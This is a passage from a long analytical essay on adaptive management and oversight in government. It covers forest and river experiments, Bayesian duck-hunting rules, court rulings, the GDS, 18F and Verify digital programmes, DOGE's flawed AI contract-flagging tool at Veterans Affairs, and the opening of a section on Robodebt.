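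Old data can sometimes eliminate a model for much less money than an experiment. White sturgeon in the Kootenai River stopped producing enough young after engineers built the Libby Dam. Walters and Josh Korman found that the timing fitted the loss of high summer flows. Loss of backwater habitat would have caused the failure many years earlier, and loss of nutrients would have caused it several years later.

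The salmon test is an example of active adaptive management, in which managers choose an action partly to learn from the results. *Appraising Adaptive Management* (Lee, 1999) describes such policies as experiments that probe how an ecosystem responds when people change their behaviour. In passive adaptive management, managers pick the course that looks best on current evidence, monitor the results and adjust. This costs less and avoids deliberate risks, but managers may learn very little. A passive manager in British Columbia could watch releases and ocean temperatures rise together for another 20 years without learning which one mattered.

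Much of what American agencies call adaptive management falls short of even the passive version. The legal scholar J.B. Ruhl (2011) notes that federal rules are full of praise for "learning while doing" but leave out the simulations and experiments. *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman 2010) calls the result "a/m-lite", a plan with no testable hypothesis and a loose promise to respond to whatever happens. In 2008 the Forest Service praised adaptive management more than twenty times in the preamble to a planning rule, but mentioned it only twice in the rule itself and did not explain how to do it.

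### The Adaptive Management Areas of the Northwest Forest Plan

The Northwest Forest Plan was the most ambitious American attempt to give officials room for active experiments. BES-Net's *The World's Largest Ecosystem Management Plan* recounts how, in the early 1990s, judges enforcing environmental laws halted the established pattern of logging in the Pacific Northwest, where the northern spotted owl was losing its old-growth forest. President Clinton convened a conference in 1993, and his administration adopted the plan a year later. It covered about 24 million acres of Washington, Oregon and northern California. Nearly 80% of the land went into reserves of various kinds, and detailed "standards and guidelines" restricted what managers could do on the rest.

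The planners regarded these restrictions as a cautious first guess. They created ten Adaptive Management Areas to find out which restrictions were necessary. The areas ranged from about 90,000 to nearly 500,000 acres and together covered about 1.5 million acres, or 6% of the region. Staff there were to test the plan's rules and assumptions, and the results could change how agencies managed the other 94%.

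The scientists who designed the areas wanted to give managers "freedom in forest management approaches". The officials who signed the final plan hoped for "localized, idiosyncratic approaches" that relied on the ingenuity of managers and communities, but they kept many of the standards and guidelines in force inside the areas. In *Learning to Manage a Complex Ecosystem*, a Forest Service evaluation, Stankey, Bormann and Clark (2006) judge that this substantially compromised the original promise.

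Staff then spent years unsure what they could do. In 2000 the plan's regional coordinating office told them they could temporarily depart from some rules, such as those limiting soil disturbance or protecting bat roosts, in approved studies designed to test those rules. In October 2003 a legal review contradicted this, concluding that a project's location in one of the areas did not by itself exempt it from anything.

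Little experimentation followed. The evaluators interviewed 50 managers, scientists and others, and found that "virtually no" work to test the standards and guidelines had taken place. In an earlier article from the same evaluation, Stankey, Bormann and colleagues (2003), in *Adaptive Management and the Northwest Forest Plan*, describe two large experiments that did start in the region:

- At Blue River, in the Central Cascades area, researchers tried out an alternative to the plan's system of reserves on 57,000 acres, basing their logging on the historical pattern of natural disturbances. The study had no control area and nobody had repeated it elsewhere.
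- In the Five Rivers drainage on the Oregon coast, the Forest Service set up a comparison of three ways to manage roads, plantations and streams. It assigned each to four randomly chosen blocks of about 1,300 acres, so that one unusual valley could not decide the result.

Bormann, Haynes and Martin (2007), in *Adaptive Management of Forest Ecosystems*, view the wider plan more favorably and present it as an exception to the general lack of success with adaptive management in large forests. Bormann, who had also worked on the critical evaluation, said in a later talk, *The evolution of adaptive management on Forest Service lands* (2014), that people had learned much from a "somewhat tortured" first decade. Agencies learned from monitoring across the region, but the areas reserved for experiments contributed much less than their designers had intended.

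### Why so few experiments took place

The clearest case of a rule stopping an experiment comes from the Little River area in Oregon. Researchers wanted to cut trees in different patterns along streams to see which would help restore large trees and add dead wood to the water for habitat. The plan prohibited logging there unless someone could show that it served the plan's goals for streams and rivers, and the study might have supplied that evidence. Fishery biologists and regulators wanted proof beforehand that the study would not harm salmon. The researchers could not guarantee this, and the study was dropped. Stankey and colleagues call this a catch-22, since people usually run an experiment because they do not know what will happen.

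The biologists were cautious because a mistake could damage a salmon run that was already in trouble, and documenting the mistake afterwards would not help those fish. Stankey and colleagues answer that the existing precautions might not work either, and the species could then decline without anyone having learned how to help the next one.

Lack of money did at least as much damage. People involved in planning the areas had informally suggested $650,000 a year for each, or $6.5 million in total. In 1994 all ten together received $400,000, about 6% of that. In 1998 the region's forest administrators ended their contributions to pay for monitoring and for surveys of rare species, and the director of the regional research station then withdrew the research money. The plan required the surveys, so species protection also cost the areas money that might have paid for experiments.

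Each area had a coordinator, who received no training and had no support staff. Most could spend only 20% to 25% of their time on the role, and one manager counted nine days in a working year of 261. Their employers did not judge them on experimenting or taking risks. One manager asked the evaluators, "how do you give people license to take risks?"

The Forest Service's regional headquarters deliberately issued no instructions for the areas, so that local managers could develop their own approaches, but it never explained this to them. The managers took the silence as evidence that headquarters did not care. Officials who had spent their careers following detailed rules did not start experimenting when the instructions stopped.

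Interviewees said that their agencies were averse to risk and that regulators, environmental groups and the public disliked any action with an uncertain outcome. This testimony needs some caution, because people whose programme has disappointed have an interest in blaming outsiders. But many interviewees also blamed their own organisations, as did the evaluators, some of whom had helped to design the programme. Stankey and colleagues conclude in the 2003 article that restrictive laws and zealous regulators cannot by themselves explain the lack of experiments, because staff had official permission to depart from some rules and hardly used it.

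### Controlled floods at Glen Canyon Dam

Experiments did go ahead on the Colorado River, where the same kind of species-protection law applied because of the endangered humpback chub. Glen Canyon Dam, upstream of the Grand Canyon, traps nearly all the sand the river once carried past the site. Without new sand, the canyon's sandbars shrink, leaving less room for campsites and less sheltered water. The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dam, can rebuild some sandbars by releasing an artificial flood that stirs up sand and drops it along the banks.

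When the agency planned its first such flood, its scientists expected sand from the tributaries to build up on the riverbed over several years of ordinary dam operation. They thought an occasional flood could then lift the sand onto the banks. In spring 1996 the agency tested this idea by releasing 45,000 cubic feet of water per second for seven days. Walters mentions the resulting beaches as a rare case of a management experiment giving useful results within days or weeks.

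The sandbars grew, but much of the sand came from the lower parts of existing bars. David Rubin and colleagues reported in 2002 that later measurements refuted the original hypothesis. Ordinary releases carried new sand away within months, so no large store built up between floods. A flood therefore had to come soon after a tributary, mainly the Paria River, delivered fresh sand.

The agency tested this timing in November 2004 and March 2008. In 2012 it adopted a protocol under which scientists track how much sand has arrived, and a flood becomes eligible for approval once there is enough. Floods followed in 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2023. The floods can rebuild sandbars, but the sandbars erode again, so the agency has to keep repeating the floods.

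The 2008 flood also affected fish. Korman and colleagues reported in 2011 that young rainbow trout were more than four times as abundant that summer as expected from the number of viable eggs. Anglers value these trout, but they are not native to the river and can compete with the legally protected humpback chub or eat its young. A flood that helped sandbars could therefore harm the chub.

Practical problems have since limited the programme. After the 2023 flood, engineers found damage in the pipes that carry water past the dam's turbines. In 2025 the agency decided against a spring flood, citing repairs to those pipes and work on a downstream slough where non-native smallmouth bass had been breeding. Officials can refuse a flood even when the protocol's trigger is met, and the sandbars keep eroding until the next one.

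### Duck hunting and four competing models

The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used adaptive management since 1995 to set its annual duck-hunting rules, which include the length of the season and how many birds each hunter may shoot. Biologists had argued for decades about two questions that affect these rules. One was whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths (additive) or, up to a point, replace deaths that would have happened anyway (compensatory). The other was how strongly reproduction falls when ducks are crowded, which biologists call density dependence.

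Two possible answers to each question gave four models of the mallard population in the middle of the continent. In 1995 the agency gave each model a weight of 25%, which represents the degree of belief in it. Each model predicts the next spring's population, and crews then count the birds in an annual survey. The agency multiplies each model's old weight by the likelihood of the observed count under that model, and divides by the total so that the new weights add up to 100%. This is Bayes' rule:

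new weight of model *i* = (old weight of *i* × likelihood under *i*) ÷ (sum of the same product over all four models)

The following update uses invented figures. A heavy hunting season follows a spring with few ducks, and the survey then finds 7.2 million mallards. Prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 million. The likelihoods are scaled so that a perfect prediction scores 1.

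| Model | Predicted mallards | Relative likelihood | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive deaths, weak density dependence | 7.0 million | 0.95 | 25% | 38% |
| Compensatory deaths, weak density dependence | 7.6 million | 0.80 | 25% | 32% |
| Additive deaths, strong density dependence | 7.8 million | 0.61 | 25% | 24% |
| Compensatory deaths, strong density dependence | 8.4 million | 0.14 | 25% | 5% |

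After one year, belief in additive deaths has risen from 50% to 62%, and belief in weak density dependence from 50% to 70%. The agency can choose hunting rules without first settling which model is right. It calculates how each available set of rules would perform under each model, averages the results using these beliefs as weights, and chooses the set with the best long-term result. People who disagree about the biology can accept the procedure because next year's count will shift the weights towards the models that predicted it better.

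By the mid-2010s the real weights favoured weak density dependence by roughly nine to one, but favoured additive over compensatory hunting deaths by only about two to one. One likely reason is that the programme is passive. The agency chooses the rules that look best for the ducks and the hunters, and it has chosen the most liberal set for these mallards year after year since the late 1990s. Alternating long and short seasons would probably have settled the argument about hunting deaths sooner, but some hunters would have lost weeks of their season.

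The duck programme had advantages over the forest areas. A survey going back to the 1950s already supplied the data, the agency had to make a decision every year anyway, and hunters and conservationists both wanted plenty of ducks. The agency had also committed to a method for basing decisions on new evidence, whereas the forest managers had no settled procedure for revising rules in response to results.

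### How often agencies run real experiments

Programmes like these are rare. Walters had taken part in 25 planning exercises for rivers and coasts over 20 years. Only seven led to fairly large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases the participants could find no practical policy to test. The rest disappeared without a visible product or got stuck in endless modelling.

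Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013) reached a similar conclusion from a broader count in *Adaptive management of biological systems*. Of the 1,336 scientific articles they found on the subject, only 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. These articles described 54 separate projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data to support them.

Neither count gives a true success rate. Walters drew on one person's career, and agencies often run projects without writing them up for journals. The 13 projects also varied greatly in how much of the method they used. Still, Walters was a leading advocate of the method and had good reason to remember its successes, yet could count only two well-designed experiments in two decades.

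Walters gives four main reasons for the failures, none of them litigation. Agencies kept refining models because they believed a detailed enough model would make a field test unnecessary. They considered experiments too expensive or too risky to rare species. Managers and researchers protected their existing programmes. Finally, people who cared about the environment disagreed about what to protect, since restoring a natural river can hurt a rare species that has adapted to the altered one. On the Great Barrier Reef, environmental groups bitterly opposed experiments on the effects of fishing and argued that computer models could answer the question.

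### What judges objected to

Agencies that try adaptive management lose in court quite often. Ruhl and Fischman found 120 federal decisions up to May 2010 that used the phrase, of which 31 dealt with whether the agency's approach was legal. The government lost more than half of those 31, a poor record given how much American judges usually defer to agencies. Some of the losses had causes other than adaptive management. In one case over forests in the Sierra Nevada, the Forest Service lost because it had considered too few alternatives, while a judge upheld the adaptive part of its plan.

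Oliver Wanger, a judge in California, issued two rulings on the pumps and dams that move water through the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers. Both cases involved fish protected by the Endangered Species Act.

| | Salmon and related fish | Delta smelt |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Water temperature reaching 56°F | Criteria in a "risk assessment matrix" |
| What had to follow | Agencies had to reopen their formal review of the water system's effects | A working group had to meet and consider changes |
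| Binding limits on operators | Yes | No |
| Ruling on the adaptive plan | Upheld | Rejected |

The smelt plan had an elaborate procedure, but it allowed the working group to meet, discuss the problem and do nothing while the fish died out. Wanger did not accuse the agency of intending this, but he found nothing in the plan to prevent it. The salmon plan came closer to having a stop rule, a condition set in advance under which a project must be halted or changed. In a later memorandum, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF, 2018) found the same pattern more widely, with courts tending to uphold plans that had specific monitoring methods and thresholds for action.

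Judges also objected when agencies used future monitoring as an excuse to ignore known problems. The Forest Service relaxed limits on campfires in a California wilderness area despite evidence of damage, saying that it could monitor the effects and adjust. A judge overturned the decision in 2007. But courts sometimes uphold vague plans. One upheld a plan to wean elk off winter feeding in Wyoming through a "structured framework" that the plan never described. Ruhl and Fischman point out that such a ruling means only that the agency broke no law, and is little evidence of whether it will learn anything.

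In the Northwest, judges protected some of the learning. In 2004 the Bush administration tried to drop the requirement to survey for rare species before logging. The original planners had justified these surveys as a way to gain missing information, and a judge ruled that the government could not abandon them without properly analysing the consequences. Two other judges made the agencies' work easier by refusing to order a new environmental study when opponents of timber sales demanded one because of new information. They did so partly because the plan already had a process for dealing with such information.

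### Does legal accountability block experiments?

The argument for changing the law to accommodate adaptive management rests mainly on a mismatch in timing. Under American administrative law, an agency is supposed to study a proposal, hear objections, make a final decision and defend it in court. An adaptive manager makes many small decisions and expects to change them. *Designing Administrative Law for Adaptive Management* (Craig and Ruhl, 2014) argues that the law must change to allow this. *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl), a later study of court cases, still finds a mismatch between the flexibility that managers need and the law's aims of transparency, public participation and finality.

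Houck (2010), in *Nature or Nuture*, contrasts Ruhl's view with that of another law professor, Bruce Pardy, who sees adaptive management as "a license to kill". Pardy worries that once officials escape legal constraints, they can call anything adaptive. The many plans that Ruhl and Fischman classify as a/m-lite partly support this worry, and the two scholars themselves warn agencies against using the method to dodge burdensome procedures.

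Court records cannot show how much legal accountability discouraged experiments, because they omit those that officials never proposed for fear of being sued. The interviews in the Northwest suggest that this fear was common. But if legal accountability had been the main obstacle, staff should have run many more experiments once they had permission to depart from the rules, and they did not. This is an imperfect test, because the permission was narrow, lasted only about three years and came after the money had gone, but it suggests that an exemption achieves little when staff lack the time, funds or encouragement to use it.

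Glen Canyon and the duck programme also count against the strong form of the claim. Both have run for decades under federal environmental law, with public procedures and the possibility of lawsuits. Unlike most of the forest areas, they had steady monitoring and a regular time when somebody had to decide what to do with the results.

The Little River study remains the best evidence for the claim, but the obstacle was a demand for proof, before approval, that the study would do no harm. No judge stopped it, and removing court review would not have met that demand. A better remedy might have been to let the regulators help design the study, to limit it to a few stretches of stream, and to agree beforehand on which signs of harm would end it. Stankey and colleagues recommend making regulators active participants in experiments, and found little evidence that the agencies had tried to gain their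 support.

Walters also suggests reducing the risk by looking for a reversible action that imitates an irreversible one. Power plants on the Hudson River kill fish larvae when they draw in water. Environmental groups wanted the New York Power Authority to build cooling towers, at a cost of up to $1 billion, but nobody knew whether the larval deaths reduced the number of adult fish. Walters describes a test in which nuclear plants would shut down for refuelling at the same time every second year, so scientists could compare years with many larval deaths to years with few. The test would cost several million dollars a year, and the operators could return to their old schedule afterwards.

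## Digital service units in Britain and the United States

Digital service units are central government teams of technologists with unusual freedom in how they hire people and buy and build software. They also had the money, time and encouragement to use that freedom, which the staff of the Northwest's forest areas mostly lacked despite having permission to depart from some rules. Britain founded the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011. The United States founded two units in 2014. 18F was a consultancy inside the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal buildings and purchasing, and the US Digital Service was a small team close to the president.

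### Who gave the units their freedom

Amanda Clarke's *Digital government units* (2019) traces digital service units to decades of outsourcing, which left governments with too few experts to judge what their suppliers were selling. The British government was spending more than £16 billion a year on computing by 2009. The coalition that took office in 2010 responded with central controls on IT contracts, property and advertising, as its Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude recalls in *Review of the cross-cutting functions and the operation of spend controls*.

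GDS could veto other departments' IT contracts and projects, and it had Maude's backing when they resisted. Ross (2015), in *Mike Bracken, former head of the Government Digital Service (GDS)*, records Bracken's view that this backing let the unit work across departments. GDS also ran the government's website and made departments report user satisfaction, cost per transaction, completion rate and digital take-up for each new service. Much of its freedom was therefore power over other departments, which faced more checks on their computing than before.

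Senior officials objected that they answered to Parliament for their own budgets and could not answer for systems that GDS controlled. Bracken told Ross that this was "pretty much nonsense", because departments already depended on each other too much for anyone to be solely accountable. This kind of resistance continued after Bracken left. Laura Gilbert told a UK Parliament committee that the government's later Incubator for Artificial Intelligence had met "mixed responses".

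The American units could not give orders. Agencies chose whether to hire 18F and paid it by the hour. Its main formal privilege was that it could appoint technologists without the usual competition, for two-year terms that could be extended by two more years. It also received start-up money from a revolving fund, on condition that it eventually recovered all its costs from clients.

For *Digital service teams in government*, Mergel (2019) interviewed 75 people from eight national teams and found that most teams had their own budgets, easier hiring and what she calls "political air cover" from a leader who absorbed criticism so that they could take risks. In a separate report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, she encouraged such teams to be willing to "operate outside the existing norms".

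18F took that attitude further than it was formally allowed to. It had to get security approval for software and signed agreements before starting work, but its managers often went ahead without them. Because 18F had exempted itself by ignoring the rules, its exemption had no scale cap, end date or reporting duty.

### GOV.UK and HealthCare.gov

GDS's best-known product is GOV.UK, the single website that replaced thousands of separate government sites and won the UK Design Museum's Design of the Year award in 2013. The team released early versions to the public and changed them as people used them, an approach programmers call agile development. Under the older "waterfall" method, officials specify everything in advance and often discover only on delivery whether the product works. With short cycles of building and testing, teams can find faults sooner.

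HealthCare.gov, the American marketplace for health insurance, was a failure of the waterfall method. It broke down at its launch in October 2013, after about $500 million in contracting fees by Clarke's account. Mergel blames poor management oversight and too much reliance on subcontractors. The White House brought in a temporary team of engineers, who got the site working, and then made the arrangement permanent by creating the US Digital Service. Because the rescue came before the unit existed, it can't be credited to the unit's special status. The engineers also worked while Congress and the press were watching the site closely.

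Evidence for the wider benefits is weaker. GDS claimed to have saved £1.7 billion in 2014, whereas Ross gives £600 million for the financial year 2014-15. The two figures may count different things, and neither comes from an independent evaluation. The National Audit Office reported in 2017 that, of the 25 "exemplar" services GDS rebuilt, 12 were expected to repay their development costs within ten years and 10 were not.

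Clarke accepts that the units have recruited talented people and built some services faster and better than was usual in government. She adds that they tended to pick easy projects first, and that a government relying on such a unit as a cure-all has only "a shallow evidence base" for doing so. Her interviews covered only five officials, all at GDS. Mergel also acknowledges that her interviews record what the teams said about themselves and cannot measure their performance.

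### GOV.UK Verify

GDS's most ambitious project was Verify, which was supposed to give people one way to prove their identity for every online government service. A user chose a company, such as Experian or the Post Office, which checked their passport, driving licence or credit history and issued a login. The department running the service then matched the user to its own records. GDS paid the companies about £22 for each new user checked to the standard level.

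The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) compared the results with GDS's own forecasts.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People signed up | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019 |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 17 by March 2018, and 19 by February 2019 |
| Attempts that succeeded | 90% | 48% |
| Benefits, 2016-17 to 2019-20 | £873 million | £217 million (GDS's revised estimate) |

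The programme and its predecessor had cost at least £154 million by September 2018, not counting what departments spent adapting their systems. The auditors could not reproduce even the reduced estimate of benefits.

The 48% success rate overstated how well Verify worked, because it excluded people who gave up before choosing a company and counted others as successes before they had reached the service they wanted. At the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, 38% of those who tried Verify in 2018 obtained an account. Of those who obtained one, 8.3% had details that did not match the agency's records, so only about 35% of those who tried reached the agency's service.

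Other departments and their users bore much of the burden. The welfare department had planned for 90% of claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, to prove their identity through Verify, but only 38% could. It expected to spend about £40 million over ten years checking the others manually. Farmers applying for subsidies had so much trouble with Verify that the payments agency went back to its old registration process, backed by drop-in centres and a telephone helpline.

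GDS published a running total of Verify's users on a public dashboard. By April 2016, a month before Verify left its public trial, 660,000 people had signed up, against a forecast of 1.4 million. The National Audit Office criticised the low take-up in March 2017. In July 2018, 27 months after the shortfall became visible, the government's own reviewers of major projects recommended closing Verify.

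GDS tried to adapt. It revised its forecasts, commissioned outside advice and introduced a less demanding identity check, which failed to attract many more users. Verify went through more than 20 reviews. All five of the programme's business cases found that the benefits justified continuing, even as the number of services expected to join fell from 100 in the 2014 version to 50 and then 46.

Something close to a stop rule changed the outcome. In May 2018 the Treasury and the Cabinet Office approved a "reset" on condition that GDS show by June that the less demanding check was viable and that departments were committed to using Verify. GDS failed both tests, and in October the government announced that it would stop funding Verify in March 2020. By then Universal Credit depended too heavily on Verify for a quick closure, and the system did not shut until 2023.

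GDS told Flood (2019), in *Government responds to highly critical GOV.UK Verify audit*, that such challenges "are to be expected" at the forefront of new technology, and pointed out that many of the services missing from its forecast had not yet moved online, had closed or no longer needed identity checks. This reasonably explains why some services never joined, but not why so many users of the connected services failed to verify their identity. In *Government flagship digital identification system failing its users*, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee noted that the benefits expected over Verify's lifetime had fallen from £2.5 billion to £366 million, and doubted even the lower figure.

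The project also exposed the limits of GDS's authority. GDS did not make Verify compulsory early on, and the tax authority kept its own login system, partly because Verify could not handle businesses or accountants acting for clients. The Cabinet Office invoiced seven departments and agencies for using Verify, but only the tax authority paid.

### 18F's finances

GSA's inspector general, an internal watchdog independent of the agency's managers, began examining 18F in December 2015 after several senior GSA officials raised concerns. GSA OIG's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) found that the unit had lost $31.66 million between its launch in March 2014 and June 2016. 18F was supposed to cover its costs, but its managers repeatedly forecast far more income than it earned. They predicted $84 million for the 2016 financial year, but the unit had earned $28 million after nine months.

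They kept hiring anyway, and staff numbers rose from 33 to 201 in two years. The purchasing service's fund was paying for this, and the head of the service advised at least three times that hiring be paused. GSA's administrator refused because demand for 18F's work was strong. Yet staff were spending 52% of their time on things no client paid for, including leave, training and 727 hours on 18F's own branding. One manager wrote that some colleagues didn't care about the losses.

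18F also started work before clients had signed agreements. In half of its 202 agreements, the period of work in the agreement began before the final signature, in one case by 287 days, and staff logged billable hours before the signature on 50 of these projects. This put between $1.3 million and $4.4 million of payments at risk. Between July 2014 and June 2016, GSA's lawyers warned 18F against the practice at least 22 times, and the finance office warned it at least 13 times.

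18F's manager for agreements answered that signing an agreement took 35 to 65 days and that clients often needed help immediately. This is the most concrete evidence from 18F that an ordinary rule delayed useful work. A faster approval process, or a small fund to cover the first weeks of a project, could have dealt with the delay without leaving payment uncertain.

GSA's leaders said that many new ventures lose money at first and other programmes paid for by the same fund were not expected to break even soon either. In *Embracing opportunities to improve and innovate* (2016), 18F thanked the inspector general, reported a 69% rise in revenue and listed new controls, including legal review of agreements and monthly billing. It also promised to cover its costs by 2019, although the inspector general had found that managers had already moved that date to 2020. GSA later concluded, in a report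 to the office that handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, that the funding source was lawful but the leaders of 18F's parent division had committed "gross mismanagement".

### Unapproved software and exposed files

During the same inquiry, the inspector general found that in October 2015 an 18F administrator had linked Slack, the unit's chat tool, to GSA staff's internal files on Google Drive. An 18F supervisor noticed the security fault on 4 March 2016 and told GSA's security officer five days later, although the rules required a report within an hour. According to GSA OIG's *GSA Data Breach* (2016), the inspector general learned of it only on 5 May and published an alert a week later.

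18F (2016) replied the next day, calling the link a mistake but denying there had been a breach. It wrote that only files staff had pasted into Slack were copied, and that none contained personal information. GSA's IT department finished its own review that August and found that the fault had exposed personal information to unauthorised users. 18F added this finding to its post in February 2017, after the inspector general had published it.

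According to a summary from GSA OIG (2017), the inspector general's second full report found that 86% of the software 18F used had no approval. None of 18F's 18 information systems had proper authorisation for the whole period from June 2015 to July 2016. 18F had set up its own approval process, and its director of infrastructure had improperly appointed himself security officer. The inspector general also blamed GSA's chief information officer for failing to enforce the rules.

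Rob Cook, who ran 18F's parent division by then, said in CyberScoop's *GSA tech chief defends 18F, says watchdog's report 'got our attention'* that the findings were "more about compliance than security". An anonymous staff member made the same distinction in Nextgov's *Auditor Thrashes 18F for IT Security Vulnerabilities, 18F Staffers Shoot Back* (2017). The distinction has some merit, since an unapproved program may be safe. Lawfare's *Why Federal IT Will Never Be Secure* also attacked the inspector general's report as the product of a "zero-defect mentality". But the Slack link was both unapproved and unsafe, and a security review might have caught it before anyone switched it on.

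Cook's view differed from Mergel's advice to such teams. In Nextgov's *18F Wants to Change the Rules, Not Break Them, Leader Says* (2017), he argued that it made no sense for 18F to follow "a different set of rules" and that the unit should get bad rules fixed for everyone.

| Fault | Visible or under way by | First known to | Outside auditors published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify far below its forecasts | April 2016 | GDS | March 2017 | 11 months |
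| 18F working without signed agreements | July 2014 | GSA's lawyers | October 2016 | 27 months |
| Slack linked to internal files | October 2015 | An 18F supervisor | May 2016 | 7 months |
| 18F systems without full authorisation | June 2015 | 18F's managers | February 2017 | 20 months |

Insiders knew about all of these faults before outsiders published them, which fits part of the candour prediction. The prediction is much less accurate about what insiders did with the knowledge. GDS adjusted its plans but never recommended stopping. 18F fixed the Slack link but kept using unapproved software, and most of its reforms came after the inspector general started asking questions.

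### The US Digital Service becomes DOGE

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that renamed the US Digital Service the United States DOGE Service. DOGE stands for Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting drive then associated with Elon Musk. The order placed a DOGE team in each agency and told agency heads to give the renamed service "full and prompt access" to all their unclassified records and computer systems. It also created a temporary DOGE organisation that would end on 4 July 2026, but that end date did not apply to the renamed service.

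The unit kept its place near the president and gained much wider access, but its staff and purpose changed. In February, 21 of the remaining employees resigned together, writing that they would not use their skills to compromise government systems or dismantle public services. GSA abolished 18F in the early hours of 1 March, and the official in charge told staff that the administration considered it "non-critical". Political backing had let both units take risks, and they had little other protection once a new president withdrew it.

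### An AI tool for cancelling veterans' contracts

One DOGE project used AI to flag contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and benefits for former members of the armed forces. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in government or health care, quickly built the tool after joining DOGE in spring 2025. In June, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation based on the tool's code and the list of contracts it had flagged.

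The program sent the text of each contract to a general-purpose language model and asked whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the department could do without it. The instructions sorted contracts by their distance from patients:

- The model was to keep direct patient care, such as bedside nursing.
- It was to keep necessary consultants whose work the department could not do itself.
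- It was to mark anything several steps removed from veterans' care as munchable.
- It was also to mark diversity programmes, and services that the department's own employees could easily take over.

These instructions required information the model did not have. A contract rarely records whether the department employs someone who could do the same job, or what would happen to patients if the work stopped. The program also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, so the model often assessed a long contract from its opening pages.

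The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who compared a handful of entries with the department's payment records would have found the error. ProPublica showed the code to half a dozen specialists in AI and procurement, and all considered it flawed.

ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts. One paid for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used to develop cancer treatments, and another for analysing blood samples in a research project. The tool may not have caused these cancellations, because officials were also reviewing contracts in other ways. The department would not give Congress a full list, so outsiders could not measure how much the tool had influenced the cancellations.

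The department's spokesman defended the use of DOGE to review contracts as a sensible precedent, and officials said staff had examined contracts before cancelling them. Lavingia admitted the code contained mistakes and said nobody should simply run it and do what it recommended. Human review was therefore the main safeguard, and how well it worked depended on whether reviewers had the time and knowledge to overrule the list. Neither the department nor DOGE published an error rate or a count of the contracts that reviewers had saved.

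An older-style digital service unit would probably have tested such a tool on a few hundred contracts that experienced buyers had already classified, which would have exposed the false values within days. Instead, the errors became public about three months after Lavingia began, because a source gave journalists the code.

### DOGE and personal data

Judges disagreed about DOGE's access to personal records. In March 2025 Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, temporarily barred the DOGE team at the Social Security Administration from seeing records that identified individuals, and extended the ban in April. The agency holds Social Security numbers, earnings and medical information for most Americans. On 6 June the Supreme Court allowed the team access while the case continued. In August an appeals court overturned a similar ban covering the Treasury, the Education Department and the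 federal personnel office.

That month Charles Borges, the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint. He alleged that DOGE staff had copied a database covering more than 300 million people to a cloud system that lacked independent security oversight. The agency replied that the data was stored in a secure environment and that it knew of no breach.

In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected the government's earlier statements to Hollander's court. It disclosed that in March 2025 members of the DOGE team had shared agency data through an outside server the agency had not approved, and that the agency could not determine exactly what they had put there. One team member had also signed an agreement about voter data with a political group that wanted to overturn election results. A separate message had included an encrypted file believed to contain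 the names and addresses of about 1,000 people.

The Supreme Court had restored the team's access seven months before this correction, so the justices ruled without knowing these facts. The lawsuit still led to the disclosure, because the government's lawyers had to correct a record they knew to be wrong. This supports the prediction about detection through court review, since officials must keep accounting for a practice while a case is live, even if judges allow it to continue.

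The DOGE team's use of an unapproved server at the Social Security Administration resembles 18F's use of unapproved software, but it involved far more sensitive data. 18F's link to Slack lasted five months before a supervisor found it, and an inspector general published the fault two months later. The public waited about ten months for an official account of the DOGE team's server use, and that account did not establish which records had gone to the server.

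### Freedom, skill and testing with users

Clarke suggests that the units may owe their successes to their methods rather than their special status. Estonia became a leader in digital government without a British-style unit, and New Zealand made similar progress through a committee of senior officials from nine agencies. Both tested or designed services around their users and shared standards across government. Two cases cannot settle the question, especially since Estonia began with few old systems to replace, but they make it hard to argue that a protected unit is necessary.

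The British and American records suggest that digital service units can succeed without most kinds of freedom from oversight. The HealthCare.gov engineers succeeded under heavy scrutiny, and the makers of GOV.UK showed unfinished work to the public rather than shielding it from disclosure. 18F spared some clients a wait of several weeks by working without signed agreements, but nothing in the inspector general's findings suggests that its staff learned anything about building better services by skipping security approval.

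Freedom in hiring is the exception. Under ordinary rules the units would have struggled to recruit designers and software engineers, and without them they could not have built or tested much. This freedom also left the checks on the products in place. The political air cover Mergel describes probably helped too, especially in GDS's first two years, when departments were defending their own websites and suppliers.

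Skill and user testing still have limits. Verify had capable staff, a supportive ministry and plenty of data about its users, but it failed largely because it needed other departments and private companies to cooperate. GDS could see early in the data that people were not signing up, but this knowledge was not enough to get the tax authority to adopt the system, or to get GDS's managers to recommend closing a flagship project on which they had already spent years.

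DOGE is the closest case to a test of what freedom achieves without experienced staff, since the American unit kept its legal position and political backing but lost most of the people with experience. The comparison is imperfect because the new staff set out to cut spending, whereas their predecessors had tried to improve services. But cutting spending also requires knowing which contracts matter to patients, and DOGE's access did not make its contract tool more accurate.

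## Robodebt, from small pilot to national debt scheme

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that automatically issued debts to welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. Like DOGE's contract tool, it used software to look for savings, but on a far larger scale. It used fixed rules and simple division rather than machine learning, but it is still relevant to AI pilots because most of the harm came from choices that any automated system requires, such as what to test, how fast to expand and who has to prove a mistake. The fault was much easier to explain than an error inside a language model, yet the government took years to abandon the scheme.

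Most of the evidence comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. The inquiry made 57 recommendations, including that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, and that it let independent experts examine the underlying rules and algorithms.

The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink programme and ran Robodebt, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for social security law. Nobody exempted the scheme from that law, but officials went ahead anyway, as officials at 18F had done.

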